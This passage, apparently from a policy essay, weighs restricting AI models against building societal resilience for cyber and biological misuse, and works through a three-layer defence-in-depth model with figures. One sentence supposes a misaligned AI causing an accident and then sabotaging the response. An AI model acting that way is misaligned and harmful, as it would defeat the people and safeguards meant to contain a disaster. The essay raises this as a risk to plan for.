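Cybersecurity has already provided a partial test of this approach. If open models caught up with Mythos Preview after four to seven months, defenders had until some time between August and November 2026 to fix the flaws in their software. That was enough time to fix many flaws in major products, but not enough to fix most of those in open-source software at the pace of mid-2026.

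In biology the delay may have been even shorter. About two months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen model that scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's overall index. The difference is within the margin of error, and the index doesn't measure skill with pathogens, so the Qwen model may have been less useful to an attacker. Still, the American rules on DNA orders will come fully into force more than two years after the Qwen model's release. There has been no known AI-assisted pandemic so far, perhaps because the models were less dangerous than Anthropic feared or because no capable attacker tried.

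Toner would not expect society to adapt well if AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. Her argument also doesn't cover loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Three layers of defence

Restriction and resilience can both reduce the same risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is:

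*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails once both have failed. The same structure can describe a smaller disaster, such as one in which an attacker releases a pathogen, health authorities fail to contain it, and essential services then collapse.

If these probabilities are 10, 50 and 20 percent, the chance of the whole disaster is 1 percent, and halving any of the three reduces it to 0.5 percent. Taking five percentage points off the first probability halves the total risk, but taking five points off the second reduces it by only a tenth.

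Every halving has the same effect in the formula, so the best place to spend money depends on what each halving costs. Suppose halving *c* costs $4 billion, halving *g* costs $20 billion and halving *e* costs $6 billion. Prevention is then the best place to start. But if a second halving of *c* would cost $10 billion, because the cheap measures are already in place, the next $6 billion should go to resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect such diminishing returns to make all three layers worth investing in when the budget is large enough.

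If most of the harm happens before anyone can react, *g* is close to 100 percent and efforts that begin after the harm starts can hardly lower it. For a large asteroid, for example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting it and securing food supplies instead of on a futile response. Prevention also becomes more valuable as *g* rises. With *e* at 20 percent, cutting *c* by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.18 points if *g* is 90 percent, but by only 0.02 points if *g* is 10 percent.

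A pandemic leaves more room for response than an asteroid, especially if health authorities detect it early and have plans ready. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the plan must still work during the disaster, so instructions for a power cut shouldn't exist only on a computer.

The layers can also affect one another. For instance, travel limits that slow a pandemic might delay research on a treatment. A misaligned AI could weaken several layers at once by causing an accident and then sabotaging the response. The formula also treats each layer as either working or failing, but a real response often reduces the damage without preventing all of it.

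### Acting in advance without restricting AI

If a response would come too late, people have to prepare beforehand. It doesn't follow that they have to restrict AI.

| | Restricts AI | Doesn't restrict AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | Withhold a model or block virology questions | Screen DNA orders, stockpile masks, install patches, buy spare transformers |
| After the harm begins | Ban a user or withdraw a model | Trace infections, develop a vaccine, restore computers from backups |

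Kapoor and Narayanan classify DNA screening as resilience, although it also prevents attacks. Much of the disagreement between supporters of prevention and of resilience is therefore about who should act. A government that buys masks years before a pandemic and a developer that withholds a model are both preparing for concentrated damage.

Supporters of restricting AI also need to show that other preparations would come too late, do too little or cost more for the same protection. This is plausible for transmissible biological agents today, because many of the other defences aren't ready. For cyberattacks, it depends on the target. A browser company may need only a few weeks' notice to patch its software, while a small hospital may lack the money and staff to protect itself however much notice it gets.

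Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it doesn't burden AI companies, but it would burden others. Taxpayers would have to pay for stockpiles, and laboratories would wait longer for DNA. AI companies could contribute money or tools. But a company can commit only itself in its safety framework, so it will tend to rely on restrictions even where a government or hospital could provide the same protection more cheaply.
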